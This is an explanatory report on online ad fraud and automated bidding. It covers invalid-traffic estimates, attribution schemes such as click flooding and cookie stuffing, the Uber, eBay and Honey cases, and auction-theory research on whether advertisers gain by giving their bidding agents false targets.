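In the ANA's benchmark for the second quarter of 2026, invalid traffic accounted for 0.1% of spending. *The State Of Ad Fraud 2026* (2026), from Fraudlogix, which sells fraud detection, reports a rate of 20.64% across 105.7 billion ad views and says that about $37 billion of American ad spending is at risk. Lunio, which also sells fraud detection, found that 5.42% of clicks on education ads were invalid in the second quarter. Its figures for LinkedIn were 15% in a study of IT and security companies and 36% in one of banking and lending. *Education brands bidding on rival names face 9.3% invalid clicks, Lunio finds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the education figures come from Lunio's own clients and do not measure the whole market.

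Part of the disagreement comes from how the share of views that are fake is converted into money. Fake views tend to be cheap, so they make up a larger share of views than of spending. If a fifth of all views were fake but cost a tenth as much as real ones, they would account for only about 2.4% of spending. Fraudlogix's $37 billion is 20.64% of roughly $179 billion, so Fraudlogix appears to have assumed that a fake view costs as much as a real one.

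The ANA's figure also comes from advertisers that submit to audits, and it can include only the invalid traffic that someone detected, so a bot that passes for a person is counted as one. The poorer performers in the benchmark lost 22.7% of their spending to ad space that nobody could measure, and any fraud there would probably not appear in the 0.1%. Adalytics, a company that analyzes ad data, found that advertisers had paid for ads served to bots that openly identified themselves and ran in known data centers. Some of these advertisers reported spending millions of dollars a year on technology to avoid bots.

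Detection companies have more to sell when fraud looks common, and ad platforms have more to sell when it looks rare. The textbook chapter *Search Engines, Ad Networks, and Fraud* recounts this old dispute. Some outside firms put click fraud at nearly one click in five, while Google argued that many such reports relied on faulty data from websites' own logs. An advertiser's own exposure depends on where its agent buys, so averaging the estimates won't reveal it. In TAG's data, slop accounted for 0.11% of one advertiser's spending and 13.84% of another's.

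### Does a platform gain from fake clicks?

A search engine earns money from every fake click it fails to catch. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, suggested in 2006 that this would not matter in the long run. He reasoned that advertisers would realize the clicks were bad and pay less for them, so "the system is, in fact, self-correcting".

In Wilbur and Zhu's model, advertisers lose nothing to fake clicks if they expect them and lower their bids to match. Two advertisers bid for one ad space, and the winner pays the loser's bid for each click. Suppose 100 customers click, and holding the space is worth $200 to one advertiser and $150 to the other. They bid $2 and $1.50 per click, and the search engine earns 100 × $1.50 = $150. If both advertisers expect another 25 clicks that are fake, a fifth of all clicks are fake, so they lower their bids by a fifth, to $1.60 and $1.20. The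 search engine still earns 125 × $1.20 = $150, so the winner pays no more than before.

The result changes when advertisers don't know how many fake clicks to expect. If two advertisers value the ad space about equally, the winner makes little profit and limits its budget in case there are many fake clicks. The search engine then earns less, so it has good reason to fight fraud. But if one advertiser values the space far more than its rival, as might happen with searches for its own brand, it would rather pay for the fake clicks than risk losing the space. Fraud then shifts some of that advertiser's profit to the search engine.

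Competitive click fraud makes the budget harder to set. A low budget limits what the advertiser can lose to dishonest websites, but a rival can exhaust it with fewer clicks. Wilbur and Zhu find that uncertainty about fraud by websites can make fraud by competitors worthwhile.

They also find that websites cheat less when they receive a share of ad revenue instead of a fixed fee per click, because fraud lowers the bids and therefore the website's own income. The effect is weak in a network of thousands of websites, where each one hardly affects the bids.

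Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya (2008), in *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks*, are more optimistic. In their model, better filtering benefits search engines, websites and advertisers, so search engines have an incentive to invest in it. The two models are partly compatible, since a search engine could gain from filtering in general and still profit from fraud in its least competitive auctions.

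Schmidt's argument depends on advertisers noticing that the clicks are bad. In Wilbur and Zhu's model, advertisers either know the amount of fraud or share a reasonable belief about it. The solar company's agent does neither. In its data, clicks from B are more likely to produce a lead than clicks from A, so it values the fake clicks more highly and the correction never begins.

Wilbur and Zhu suggest that a neutral third party should audit the search engines' filters. Advertisers can't easily do this themselves, because a search engine that explained its methods in detail would also teach fraudsters how to evade the filters. Google says it discloses the specifics only to auditors. It also says it is unlikely to identify all invalid traffic, because nobody can always know who a user is or what they intend.

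### What Google refunds

In 2006 Google paid $90 million to settle *Lane's Gifts v. Google*, a lawsuit over click fraud. Under its current policy, Google doesn't charge for invalid traffic it catches before billing, and it issues a credit for traffic it catches later "where appropriate and possible". On November 12, 2026, Google began showing advertisers how much it had left off their bills and how much it had credited, as the company announced in *We're introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads* (Sharma, 2026). *Google Ads Rolls Out New Invalid Traffic Overview Card* (Osmundson, 2026) adds that the savings shown are estimates and that advertisers can also get reports on individual campaigns.

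This is more than advertisers could see before, but both amounts cover only what Google detected. A large saving could mean that the filters work well, or that a campaign attracts a lot of fraud and more of it is getting through. Sharma also says Google reduced advertisers' exposure to invalid leads by an average of 30% so far in 2026. Without a starting level, an advertiser can't tell how many fake leads remain.

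Refunds also leave the agent's data unchanged unless someone corrects it. Google concedes in a help page that came to light in September that its filters "don't prevent invalid leads on their own", since most checks happen after the ad has appeared. *Google Ads filters miss fake leads* (Rijo, 2026) notes that a credit doesn't remove a false entry from the advertiser's sales records. Google's help pages also don't explain whether its bidder stops learning from a conversion once Google has classified the click as invalid. If source B were a website in Google's network, the solar company might recover its $1,000 for week 4 and still have 200 fake names to call. The bidder might also keep treating visitors like B's as the best prospects.

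The help page makes checking leads partly the advertiser's job. It recommends a captcha, a confirmation email and validation on the advertiser's own server. None of these is foolproof, given that Methbot's bots were getting past captchas a decade ago. A confirmation email does help when real people enter invented addresses, another problem Google mentions.

### Customers who send an assistant

Much of this filtering depends on distinguishing people from software. Suppose a homeowner asks an AI assistant to get three quotes for solar panels. The assistant searches the web, clicks the company's ad and fills in the form. The lead is as good as any from source A, even though no person clicked the ad.

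| | Someone may buy | Nobody will buy |
|---|---|---|
| A person clicks | A homeowner comparing installers | A worker at a click farm |
| Software clicks | An assistant collecting quotes for a homeowner | Source B's bots |

Current filters mostly sort software by whether it identifies itself. HUMAN, a company that detects bots, sees tens of millions of ad requests each week that it associates with AI, and it filters out all of them. It classes software that identifies itself, including the agents of every major provider, as general invalid traffic. Software that hides what it is counts as sophisticated invalid traffic, the category for bots that imitate people.

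Filtering out assistants makes sense for ad views, because an advertiser that pays to show someone a video gets nothing when an assistant loads it. But if the filter discards an assistant's click and the homeowner then signs a contract, the agent never learns that the ad worked. If the filter lets assistants through, though, fraudsters could label their bots as assistants.

The industry has not agreed on an answer. MediaPost's *IAB Opens AI Bot Guidance For New Web Rules* summarizes IAB Tech Lab's guidance on how websites can give AI systems access or limit it. In July 2026, the Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* acknowledged that AI tools have blurred the line between human and agentic activity. It lists "agentic validity", the question of how to count ads that an AI agent encounters on a person's behalf, as a gray area of invalid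 traffic. The council expects to complete its new AI standards in phases through early 2027.

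## How do sellers of advertising claim sales they did not cause?

An advertiser tired of paying for bots might pay only when someone buys, as merchants do in affiliate marketing. An affiliate is a website, blogger or video maker that links to a merchant and earns a commission, perhaps 10% of the price, when someone follows the link and buys something. Most merchants use an affiliate network, a company that tracks the links and pays the commissions. Edelman and Brandi (2015), in *Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing*, note that one network, Commission Junction, called the arrangement "low risk" because the merchant pays nothing until there is a sale.

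A dishonest affiliate can claim a sale without inventing a customer, by finding someone who is about to buy and making the merchant's records show that it sent them. Kevin Frisch, then head of performance marketing at Uber, recalled his team wondering how anyone could be defrauding the company. "We only pay when there's an actual rider who takes a trip," he said, according to the marketing company Wytlabs. Uber came to believe that much of the credit claimed for these real riders was false.

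The industry calls it attribution fraud when someone fakes a click to claim credit for a sale. Ads that happen to reach likely buyers can also get too much credit without any dishonesty.

### Three ways to get the last click

Last-click attribution treats a recorded click as evidence that an ad persuaded someone. Dishonest sellers have found several ways to get clicks recorded without persuading anyone.

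| Scheme | What the seller does | What it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Click flooding | Reports clicks from huge numbers of phones whose owners clicked nothing | A click made days before an install can still earn the credit |
| Click injection | Uses an app on the phone to report a click just before an install | The latest click wins, whatever came before it |
| Cookie stuffing | Loads a merchant's affiliate link in the background of another web page | The merchant checks for a cookie, not for a click |

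A network that uses flooding registers false clicks on as many phones as it can, because it doesn't know who will install the advertiser's app. It then waits for some of the phones' owners to install the app on their own.

Click injection is more precise, but it requires software on the phone. The technology site Input describes "battery saver" apps that gained deep access to people's phones. When someone typed "Uber" into Google's app store, the battery app sent a false click and claimed credit for the install. Because its click came last, it could also take credit from a real ad the person had clicked a minute earlier.

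A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a browser so that it can recognize the visitor later. When someone clicks an affiliate link, the merchant or network stores a cookie that identifies the affiliate, who earns a commission if the person buys within a set time, often 7 to 30 days. In cookie stuffing, a dishonest page triggers the storing of this cookie without the visitor seeing it, which can be done from a single dot in a banner ad.

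The largest known case involved eBay. Shawn Hogan ran a network that placed banner ads on other people's websites, and its code made visitors' computers request eBay's home page so that eBay would store Hogan's cookie. Prosecutors said in the indictment that Hogan's commissions from eBay came to over $15 million across 2006 and 2007, more than any other affiliate earned. The second-highest-paid affiliate, Brian Dunning, received more than $5 million and faced similar charges. Both pleaded guilty, and courts sentenced Hogan to five months in prison and Dunning to 15.

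The indictments also allege that both men avoided placing cookies on computers in areas where they thought eBay, its affiliate network and their investigators worked. According to an FBI report that Edelman and Brandi cite, Hogan admitted that he stuffed only one cookie per internet address. An investigator who repeated a test from the same address would therefore have seen nothing the second time.

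Popular companies are the most exposed to untargeted cookie stuffing, because a random browser is much more likely to belong to someone who will visit eBay this week than to a future customer of a small shoe shop. Apps that many people install without seeing an ad are similarly exposed to click flooding.

An advertiser that rewards results can end up rewarding fraud. LinkShare, another affiliate network, gave awards to its fastest-growing affiliates but had to revoke them three times in a row because the winners had been stuffing cookies.

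### A network that floods phones

Suppose 10,000 people install a company's app in a month without any prompting. An ad network has registered false clicks on 30% of their phones, so it gets credit for 3,000 installs it did not cause. At $5 per install, the company pays the network $15,000 for them.

Suppose the company also spends $10,000 on real ads, which bring in another 2,000 installs. People who click a real ad often install the app within minutes, which leaves little time for a random false click to arrive in between. The table therefore assumes that flooding takes no credit from the real ads, but that an injection app on 30% of phones takes 30% of the real ads' credit as well.

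| | No fraud | Click flooding | Click injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs credited to real ads | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Installs credited to the dishonest network | 0 | 3,000 | 3,600 |
| Installs recorded as unpaid | 10,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Total installs | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Reported cost per install, real ads | $5.00 | $5.00 | $7.14 |
| Reported cost per install, dishonest network | – | $5.00 | $5.00 |

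Going by the last column, an agent that minimizes the cost per credited install would move money from the real ads to the dishonest network. If it moved all the money, total installs would fall to 10,000. The network could easily absorb the extra money by getting its app onto more phones. With its app on 60% of phones, the network would get credit for 6,000 installs, still at $5 each. Real ads usually get more expensive as they run out of people who are easy to win over, so the dishonest network would look better the more the agent spent on it.

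Checking the quality of the customers would have helped the solar company, but it doesn't help here, because these customers are real people who chose the app unprompted. They may well use it more than the people the ads brought in, so a company that raised its bids for networks with loyal customers could end up paying the dishonest network more.

A holdout that measures total installs would expose this fraud, as long as the company assigns the groups itself. People in both groups would install the app at the same rate, however many clicks the network invented. A cruder test is to stop paying and see whether total installs fall.

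### What happened when Uber switched off its ads

Uber tried this in 2017. Frisch later said on the podcast Marketing Today that the company had turned off $100 million of its $150 million annual ad spending and "basically saw no change in our number of rider app installs". Many installs that Uber had credited to ads now showed up as unpaid. indi.ca's *How Uber Discovered That 80% of Its Ads Were Useless* adds that Frisch began by cutting 10%, and that the cuts eventually reached $120 million. Birmingham's *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem* also gives the $100 million figure, but both articles rely on the same interview, so they don't independently confirm it.

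In June 2019, Uber made a similar claim in a lawsuit against five ad networks that had received a total of $70 million between 2015 and 2017. According to the complaint, as summarized in AdExchanger's *Is Uber's New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?*, total installs did not drop substantially when Uber suspended the campaign in March 2017, and unpaid installs rose by almost exactly as much as paid ones fell.

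AdExchanger calls this a telltale sign that the networks were taking credit for installs they didn't deserve. The pattern is good evidence that the ads had little effect, but it doesn't show that anyone cheated. eBay saw almost the same pattern, with no fraud involved, when it stopped advertising on searches for its own name. Uber's test also had no comparison group, and 2017 was a turbulent year for the company, so other events could have raised or lowered its installs.

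The click records are the complaint's better evidence of fraud. One of the networks, YouAppi, reported 55,430 clicks a day on Uber ads in a flashlight app that had only 54,735 daily users. Another, BidMotion, said it bought most of its ad space through exchanges such as MoPub, but MoPub told Uber it knew of no such purchases. According to Uber, most of the reported clicks also lacked the code that identifies a particular phone, so the company that matched Uber's installs to clicks had to guess from the phone's other characteristics. This made false clicks easier to pass off as real. These are all allegations. YouAppi contested the suit, and the court scheduled a trial for May 2021.

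Uber sued its former ad agency, Fetch, in September 2017, alleging in a federal complaint that Fetch had defrauded it of "tens of millions of dollars", as Courthouse News' *Uber v Fetch* reports. Uber dropped that case in December and said it would continue in a San Francisco court, according to PYMNTS. By the end of 2018 it had withdrawn its complaint altogether. Fetch sued Uber for more than $19.7 million in unpaid invoices.

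Phunware, an ad network that Fetch had hired, sued Uber in 2017 for $3 million in unpaid invoices, and Uber responded with fraud claims of up to $17 million. Uber's law firm, Reed Smith, says most of the installs Phunware claimed came from click flooding. Much of the traffic came from ads that sent people to an app store whether or not they clicked. Two Phunware employees had investigated and found false billing, but the company carried on. In October 2016 an employee wrote that it was time to "spin some more BS to Uber to keep the lights on".

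According to AdExchanger's *Inside Uber’s Fraud Suit Against Phunware*, Uber's complaint also alleges that Phunware wrote scripts that picked app names at random from a list and reported them as the places where Uber's ads had run. Uber said one ad that Phunware reported in the game *Temple Run 2* had actually appeared on a pornographic search engine.

No court tested these claims at trial. On August 12, 2020, the judge struck out both Phunware's complaint and its answer to Uber's claims as a sanction, according to Phunware's *Settlement Agreement and Mutual General Release*. Reed Smith says the judge did so because Phunware had destroyed evidence, including a whistleblower's files and logs of where the ads had run, and that the court then issued a default judgment for Uber. In October the two sides settled for $6 million, of which Phunware paid $4.5 million and its insurer the rest, according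 to Benzinga's *Phunware In 8-K Discloses On Oct. 9, Co. Entered Settlement Agreement* (2020). All parties denied wrongdoing. The sanction concerned Phunware's handling of evidence, and a court can issue a default judgment against a defendant that has no defense before it without weighing the evidence of fraud.

Augustine Fou, a fraud researcher, told AdExchanger that advertisers share the blame when they push for more installs than legitimate ads can deliver. An AI agent with a large budget and a target cost per install creates the same pressure.

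### A browser extension at the checkout

Honey is a free browser extension that searches for coupons when someone is about to pay on a shopping website. PayPal bought it in 2020 for about $4 billion. Honey earns commissions from merchants as an affiliate, although the shopper has already reached the checkout by the time it appears.

YouTubers and other online creators sued PayPal in December 2024. They allege that when a shopper interacted with Honey's pop-up, even just to close it, the extension briefly opened a hidden tab. The tab imitated a visit through an affiliate link and replaced the creator's identifier with PayPal's. The creators say this happened even when Honey had found no coupon.

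Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the case on November 21, 2025, but allowed the creators to try again. She agreed with PayPal that the creators could trace their lost commissions only to last-click attribution, a system outside PayPal's control, and not to Honey. Because that system pays whoever has the last click, the creators could not assume that sending the customers entitled them to the commissions. They had to show what their contracts promised, but their complaint did not include the terms. According to Bloomberg Government's *PayPal’s Honey Sheds Influencers’ Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit* (2025), the judge considered this the main problem.

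The creators' new filing, the *Second Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2026), brought by Ahntourage Media and ten other plaintiffs, quotes the contracts. A contract with Dell, for example, pays the affiliate whose link is the last one a visitor uses to reach Dell's site. The complaint also describes two test purchases that differed only in whether the tester used Honey. The creator whose link the tester had clicked received a commission on the purchase made without Honey and nothing on the one made with it.

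The same complaint alleges that Honey behaved properly when it judged that a user might be a tester. Affiliate networks require extensions to "stand down", meaning that they must not replace an affiliate's identifier when the shopper arrived through that affiliate's link. Honey allegedly obeyed this rule only if at least one of these conditions was met:

- The user's account was less than 30 days old.
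- The user had fewer than 65,000 of Honey's reward points, another sign of a new account.
- The merchant was on a short list with special rules, such as eBay, where Honey always stood down.
- The browser held cookies that suggested the user had logged in to an affiliate network's own tools.

The complaint cites tests by Ben Edelman, the co-author of the 2015 study, who compared Honey's behavior to "Dieselgate", the scandal over Volkswagen cars that reduced their emissions only during tests. If the allegation is true, a merchant could have tested Honey repeatedly with new accounts and found nothing wrong. Hogan's precautions against eBay's investigators would have had the same effect.

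PayPal acknowledged in January 2026 that code of this kind had existed. It said the code predated its purchase of Honey, affected less than 0.1% of Honey's traffic and was no longer active, according to PPC Land (2026). MegaLag, the YouTuber whose investigation preceded the lawsuits, replied that the percentage means little without a date. The rules were stored on remote servers, so Honey could apply them to more or fewer people without updating the extension. The affiliate network Awin said its investigation confirmed that Honey broke its policies. Another network, Rakuten Advertising, expelled Honey in January and readmitted it by May.

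On June 22, 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let every claim go forward. Its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026) holds that the quoted contracts plausibly entitle the creators to the commissions, because theirs was the last link that had actually sent the shopper to the merchant. At this stage a court assumes that the allegations are true, so the court did not find that PayPal did anything wrong. The Performance Marketing Association's *Key Takeaways from Honey Browser Lawsuit Dismissal* reports a tentative trial date in late 2027.

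The two rulings are compatible. Honey earned its commissions under the rule if "last click" means the latest identifier in the browser, but not if it means the last link that brought the shopper to the site. If a merchant doesn't define the phrase, it is harder to say who broke the rule.

PayPal also argued that some of the purchases would never have happened without Honey's coupons and rewards. The judge accepted that this might be true, but said it would affect the amount of damages, not whether the creators could sue. For a merchant, the central question is whether Honey caused the sale, since a coupon that wins a sale may be worth a commission. Merchants can't tell from the contracts and cookies, but they could find out with a holdout, in which some shoppers aren't shown the offers.

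When an extension intercepts a referral under last-click attribution, the merchant normally pays one commission, which goes to the extension instead of the creator. PPC Land says that merchants pay twice, but that would happen only if the creator could then claim the commission from the merchant too. Merchants lose more directly when no affiliate sent the shopper, because they pay a commission on a sale they would have made without one. Their records also become misleading. An agent deciding which affiliates to keep would see many sales from the extension and few from the creators who had brought in the customers.

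### Who catches dishonest affiliates

Merchants usually delegate the policing of affiliates. Edelman and Brandi compared three kinds of manager: the merchant's own staff, outside specialists who run programs for several merchants, and the affiliate networks, which offer management as an extra service.

In their example, a specialist might charge 20% of the commissions a merchant pays, while a network might charge the same 20% for management and another 30% for tracking.

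| Who runs the program | What the manager can see | Extra fee when commissions rise by $1 |
|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | What the network chooses to share | Usually none |
| Outside specialist | Data from several merchants | $0.20 |
| Affiliate network | Data from every merchant it serves | $0.50 |

Affiliate networks have the best information about cheating but the least financial reason to act on it. A network that catches an affiliate cheating one merchant may also have to expel the affiliate from every other merchant's program and lose those fees too.

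In February and March 2012, Edelman and Brandi looked for fraud against 4,523 merchants, using software that imitated people browsing the web. The software loaded more than two million pages and caught 4,815 affiliates cheating 2,446 of the merchants. Edelman and Brandi could identify who managed the affiliate program for 62% of merchants, mostly from the contact address the merchant gave affiliates.

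Edelman and Brandi divide the fraud into clear violations and a gray area. Nearly everyone in the industry regarded cookie stuffing and adware (software that redirects a shopper through an affiliate's link) as clear violations. Opinions differed on typosquatting, which means registering a misspelled version of a merchant's web address and sending visitors on through an affiliate link. They also differed on loyalty software, which promises rebates or points and claims a commission when the user visits a merchant. Edelman and Brandi consider both practices contrary to merchants' interests but place them in the gray area.

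Edelman and Brandi's estimates, given the type of statistical model they used, imply that programs run by networks had about 31% less adware than those run in-house, but about 40% more typosquatting. Because typosquatting was about six times as common as adware, network-run programs had more fraud overall. Programs run by outside specialists had less cookie stuffing than in-house ones, and otherwise did about as well.

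Edelman and Brandi conclude that better information helps to catch clear violations, while better incentives help in the gray area. The evidence about incentives is stronger. When they combined adware and cookie stuffing, the networks' advantage was only weakly significant, and not significant once they accounted for differences such as the merchant's industry. The networks' poorer record in the gray area persisted, but it came entirely from typosquatting, since loyalty software was about equally common under all three kinds of manager.

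Merchants also chose their managers, so something else about the merchants could explain part of the difference. Edelman and Brandi argue that this is unlikely because merchants rarely thought about fraud when choosing. Edelman and Brandi also estimate that their software caught at most a tenth of the fraud, and fraud that nobody can detect may follow a different pattern.

Honey is much like the loyalty software in the study, and its history raises the same question about networks. According to PPC Land's account of the amended complaint, internal emails show that Honey repeatedly violated Rakuten's stand-down policy between July 2020 and May 2025. Rakuten kept Honey on the network and continued to earn fees from its sales. If the emails show what the creators say they do, knowing about the violations was not enough to make Rakuten remove Honey, even though the rule was clear.

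An AI agent that manages affiliates could have the weaknesses of both an in-house manager and a network. Like an in-house manager, it would see only the data that the networks share with the merchant. If the merchant judged it by credited sales, it would also have a network's reason to keep any affiliate that brings them in. Salaried staff did better in the gray area, Edelman and Brandi think, because they had reasons to care about the company's profit that did not depend on the size of the affiliate program.

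## Should an advertiser tell its own bidding agent the truth?

Like sellers, an advertiser can mislead its own bidding agent, by giving it a false target. This can help the advertiser even if the agent is loyal, because rivals' software reacts to what the agent does, and a false target can change that reaction in the advertiser's favor. If rivals didn't react, a false target should make the agent serve the advertiser's true goal less well.

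*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives an example with two firms that make the same product. Each firm tells its software agent what a unit costs to make, and the agents then repeatedly decide how much to produce. In a version with round numbers, a unit actually costs $60, and the market price is $120 minus $1 for every unit the two firms make together.

| Reported cost | Units made | Price | Profits |
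|---|---|---|---|
| Both report $60 (the truth) | 20 and 20 | $80 | $400 and $400 |
| One reports $45, the other $60 | 30 and 15 | $75 | $450 and $225 |
| Both report $48 | 24 and 24 | $72 | $288 and $288 |

An agent told that units cost $45 makes more of them. This lowers the price, so the rival's agent cuts back, and the firm that lied gains more from that cutback than it loses by overproducing. Without the lie, its agent would not have overproduced, because it treats the rival's behavior as fixed and picks the best response to it.

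The firms are therefore playing their own game, in which each chooses what to report to its agent. Kolumbus and Nisan call such a game manipulation-free if nobody can gain by lying while everyone else tells the truth. This game is not manipulation-free. It resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because in its equilibrium (the last row) neither firm can gain by changing its report, yet both earn less than if they had both been honest.

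### Two learning agents in an auction

In a second-price auction for a single ad space, someone who bids by hand has no reason to lie. The bid determines only whether the bidder wins, since the rival's bid sets the price. Suppose the space is worth 50 cents to a bidder who bids 60. The extra 10 cents matter only if the rival bids between 50 and 60 cents, and then the bidder pays more than the space is worth. Bidding less than 50 cents can only make the bidder lose auctions worth winning. Economists call an auction with this property truthful. A first-price auction isn't truthful, because a bidder who bids the full value gains nothing by winning.

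Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, study software agents that learn to bid for users. Each user reports a value to an agent, which then enters a long series of auctions for the same kind of item. The agent tries to minimize its regret, which is the difference between the payoff it would have received from the best single bid in hindsight and the payoff it actually received. One common method, multiplicative weights, gives every possible bid a weight. After each auction, the agent increases the weights of bids that would have done well, then picks its next bid at random, with each bid's probability proportional to its weight.

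In the main example, one user values the item at $1 and the other at 50 cents, and both report their values truthfully. In a second-price auction, the $1 user should win and pay 50 cents. In the simulation, this user wins almost every time but pays only about 27 cents on average.

This happens because the losing agent stops learning. At first both agents bid almost at random. The $1 user's agent soon learns that any bid above 50 cents wins, and since its own bid doesn't affect the price, all such bids do equally well. From then on the other agent loses every auction, no matter what it bids. Every bid earns it zero, so its weights stop changing and its bids remain spread between zero and 50 cents. They lean slightly toward the top of that range because higher bids won a few of the early auctions.

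Suppose the first user values the item at 40 cents instead of $1. If they report this honestly, they will almost certainly lose to the 50-cent user. But if they report $1, the agents behave as before, and the first user wins an item worth 40 cents to them for about 27 cents.

| True value 40 cents, rival reports 50 cents | Reports 40 cents | Reports $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | Loses; gains nothing | Wins at about 27 cents; gains about 13 cents |
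| First-price auction | Loses; gains nothing | Wins at about 50 cents; loses about 10 cents |

In a first-price auction, every cent the winner bids above what it needs to win is wasted. The $1 user's agent therefore lowers its bid until the rival starts to win. The rival's agent learns from those wins to bid close to its full 50 cents, and the first agent settles just above that. The users get the result that a second-price auction was supposed to give them, so neither gains by lying. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for two bidders and a broad class of learning methods, provided the bids settle into a stable pattern.

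### The game between the users

In the second-price case, a user who intends to win does best to report as high a value as possible. A very high report makes the user's agent bid low less often in the early rounds, so the rival's agent has fewer of the early wins that would push its bids up. The average price then approaches half of the rival's report. The strategy fails if the rival's report is close to twice the user's true value, because the user would win at a loss.

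Many outcomes of this game are stable. One user exaggerates and wins, and the other can report almost anything because it loses anyway. The winner may not be the user who values the item more, and Kolumbus and Nisan see no natural way to predict which outcome users will reach or how much the seller will earn.

In first-price auctions, honesty also stops being an advertiser's best strategy when more than one ad space is for sale. Kolumbus and Nisan simulate an auction for two spaces on a page, where the top one gets twice as many clicks and each advertiser pays its own bid per click. Both advertisers value a click at $1. In equilibrium, one reports the highest value it can to its agent and the other reports about 54 cents. The platform receives 11% of the total value of the clicks, compared with 31% if both are honest. Each advertiser would rather be the one that exaggerates, but if both do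 so, both lose money. These figures come from a formula that closely matches the simulations but that Kolumbus and Nisan could not derive from theory.

### When the report is a budget or a target

Advertisers usually report a budget or a target CPA, not a value per ad. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) examines whether they should report these truthfully. In its model, each advertiser wants as many conversions as possible within its true limit. Once advertisers report their limits, their automated bidders reach an equilibrium, in which no bidder can win more without breaking its reported limit.

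An auction is auto-bidding incentive compatible if an advertiser always does at least as well by reporting honestly as by reporting falsely. The same reports can lead to several equilibria, and this must hold whichever of them occurs.

| Auction | Is honesty always best? |
|---|---|
| Second-price | No |
| Any other truthful auction that always sells, treats bidders alike and depends only on the ratio of their bids | No |
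| First-price, when software can choose each bid separately | No |
| First-price with uniform bidding | Yes |

In uniform bidding, the software sets each bid by multiplying the ad's expected conversions by the same amount. In a first-price auction with uniform bidding, raising one advertiser's limit never lowers anyone's bids. Its rivals face equal or higher prices and can't win anything new, so only that advertiser can gain. Understating a limit is therefore never useful, and overstating it risks breaking the true one. But uniform bidding isn't the best strategy in first-price auctions, and Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that an advertiser might get around uniform bidding by splitting a campaign into several with different limits.

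Their counterexample for target CPAs has two advertisers in a second-price auction, with three blocks of ad space for sale. Shop A can afford $6 per conversion and shop B can afford $7 (all money amounts here are multiplied by ten).

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversions A would get | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Conversions B would get | 10 | 13 | 100 |
| Bids if A reports $6 | A $400, B $238 | A $300, B $309 | A $200, B $2,380 |
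| Bids if A reports $4 | A $640, B $120 | A $480, B $156 | A $320, B $1,200 |

If A is honest, it may win only block 1, which gives it 40 conversions at $5.95 each. Adding block 2 would raise its average to $7.82, above its limit. If A reports $4, it can win blocks 1 and 2, which give it 70 conversions at $3.94 each. B can't take block 2 back because B's average would rise to $7.08.

A's software bids more when its target is lower because, in a second-price auction, A's bid sets the price for B. The high bid makes block 2 too expensive for B, so B's software keeps its bids low, and those low bids keep A's average under $4.

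However, A is not certain to gain by lying. The bids in the last row would also be an equilibrium if A had honestly reported $6. Alimohammadi and colleagues say that no other equilibrium exists when A reports $4, but they assume in their proof that A's software bids at least $10 per expected conversion. If it bids only $4 and B's software bids $20, B wins all three blocks and A can't afford to take any. The example therefore compares an unfavorable equilibrium for an honest A with a favorable one for a dishonest A.

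Lying helps in this example partly because A and B want different things. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that, with two advertisers, honesty is best in both first-price and second-price auctions if the advertisers' values for different ads are well aligned. They conclude that advertisers have less reason to lie when competition for every ad is intense, and that first-price auctions probably reward honesty in many real markets.

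### Cautious and optimistic advertisers

Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, consider the original definition too strict, because it compares the worst result of honesty with the best result of lying. They propose two alternatives, one in which a cautious advertiser compares the worst equilibrium under each report, and another in which an optimistic advertiser compares the best.

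Liaw and Zhu prove that neither kind of advertiser gains by understating its target CPA in a second-price auction. They don't consider overstating, since that could cause the advertiser to exceed its true limit. They also assume that the software never bids less than the target for each expected conversion. Under that assumption, A in the example gets no conversions at worst and 70 at best, whether it reports $4 or $6.

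The proof covers any number of advertisers if the software can choose each bid separately, but only two if bids are uniform. The version for any number of advertisers relies on equilibria in which winners bid infinitely high for the ads they win. This costs them nothing extra in a second-price auction while rivals' bids stay the same, but real software is unlikely to bid this way. Liaw and Zhu leave budgets for later work. Without a minimum bid, an advertiser's best result is to win everything and its worst is to win nothing, whatever budget it reports, so neither test helps much in judging whether to report the budget truthfully.

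Many advertisers care about the likely outcome rather than the best or worst case. In *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, Li and Tang (2022) start from one equilibrium and follow the bids as they adjust to a new report. They show that an advertiser in a second-price market can win more after lowering its target CPA. Liaw and Zhu's result doesn't rule this out, because the market may move from a bad equilibrium to a better one.

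### What would make honesty pay?

Lying can also make up for weak software. *Incentive Mechanism Design for ROI-constrained Auto-bidding* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a paper partly from the Chinese search company Baidu, describes an advertiser with a true target CPA of $4. Two ads are for sale, each certain to produce a conversion, and the highest rival bids are $5 and $1. If the software bids the reported target, an advertiser that reports $4 wins one conversion for $1. If it reports more than $5, it wins both for $6, an average of $3, which is still within its true target. Better software would win both with an honest report, because it would bid more than $5 for the first ad as long as the average stayed within $4.

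The paper proves that telling the truth is always best for the advertiser only if the software delivers an average CPA exactly equal to the target. If a target of $10 brought conversions at an average of $5, an advertiser that could afford only $5 per conversion would benefit from reporting $10. The advertiser's payoff must also never fall as its target rises.

Google's bidder has moved closer to this condition since August because it now aims for the target itself. Advertisers aren't necessarily better off, since a rule can make honesty the best policy just by removing what they used to gain from a loose target. The condition is also harder to meet for advertisers that want profit rather than as many conversions as possible. If the platform doesn't know what a conversion is worth to them, only a trivial system would make them honest.

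### Do the assumptions hold in practice?

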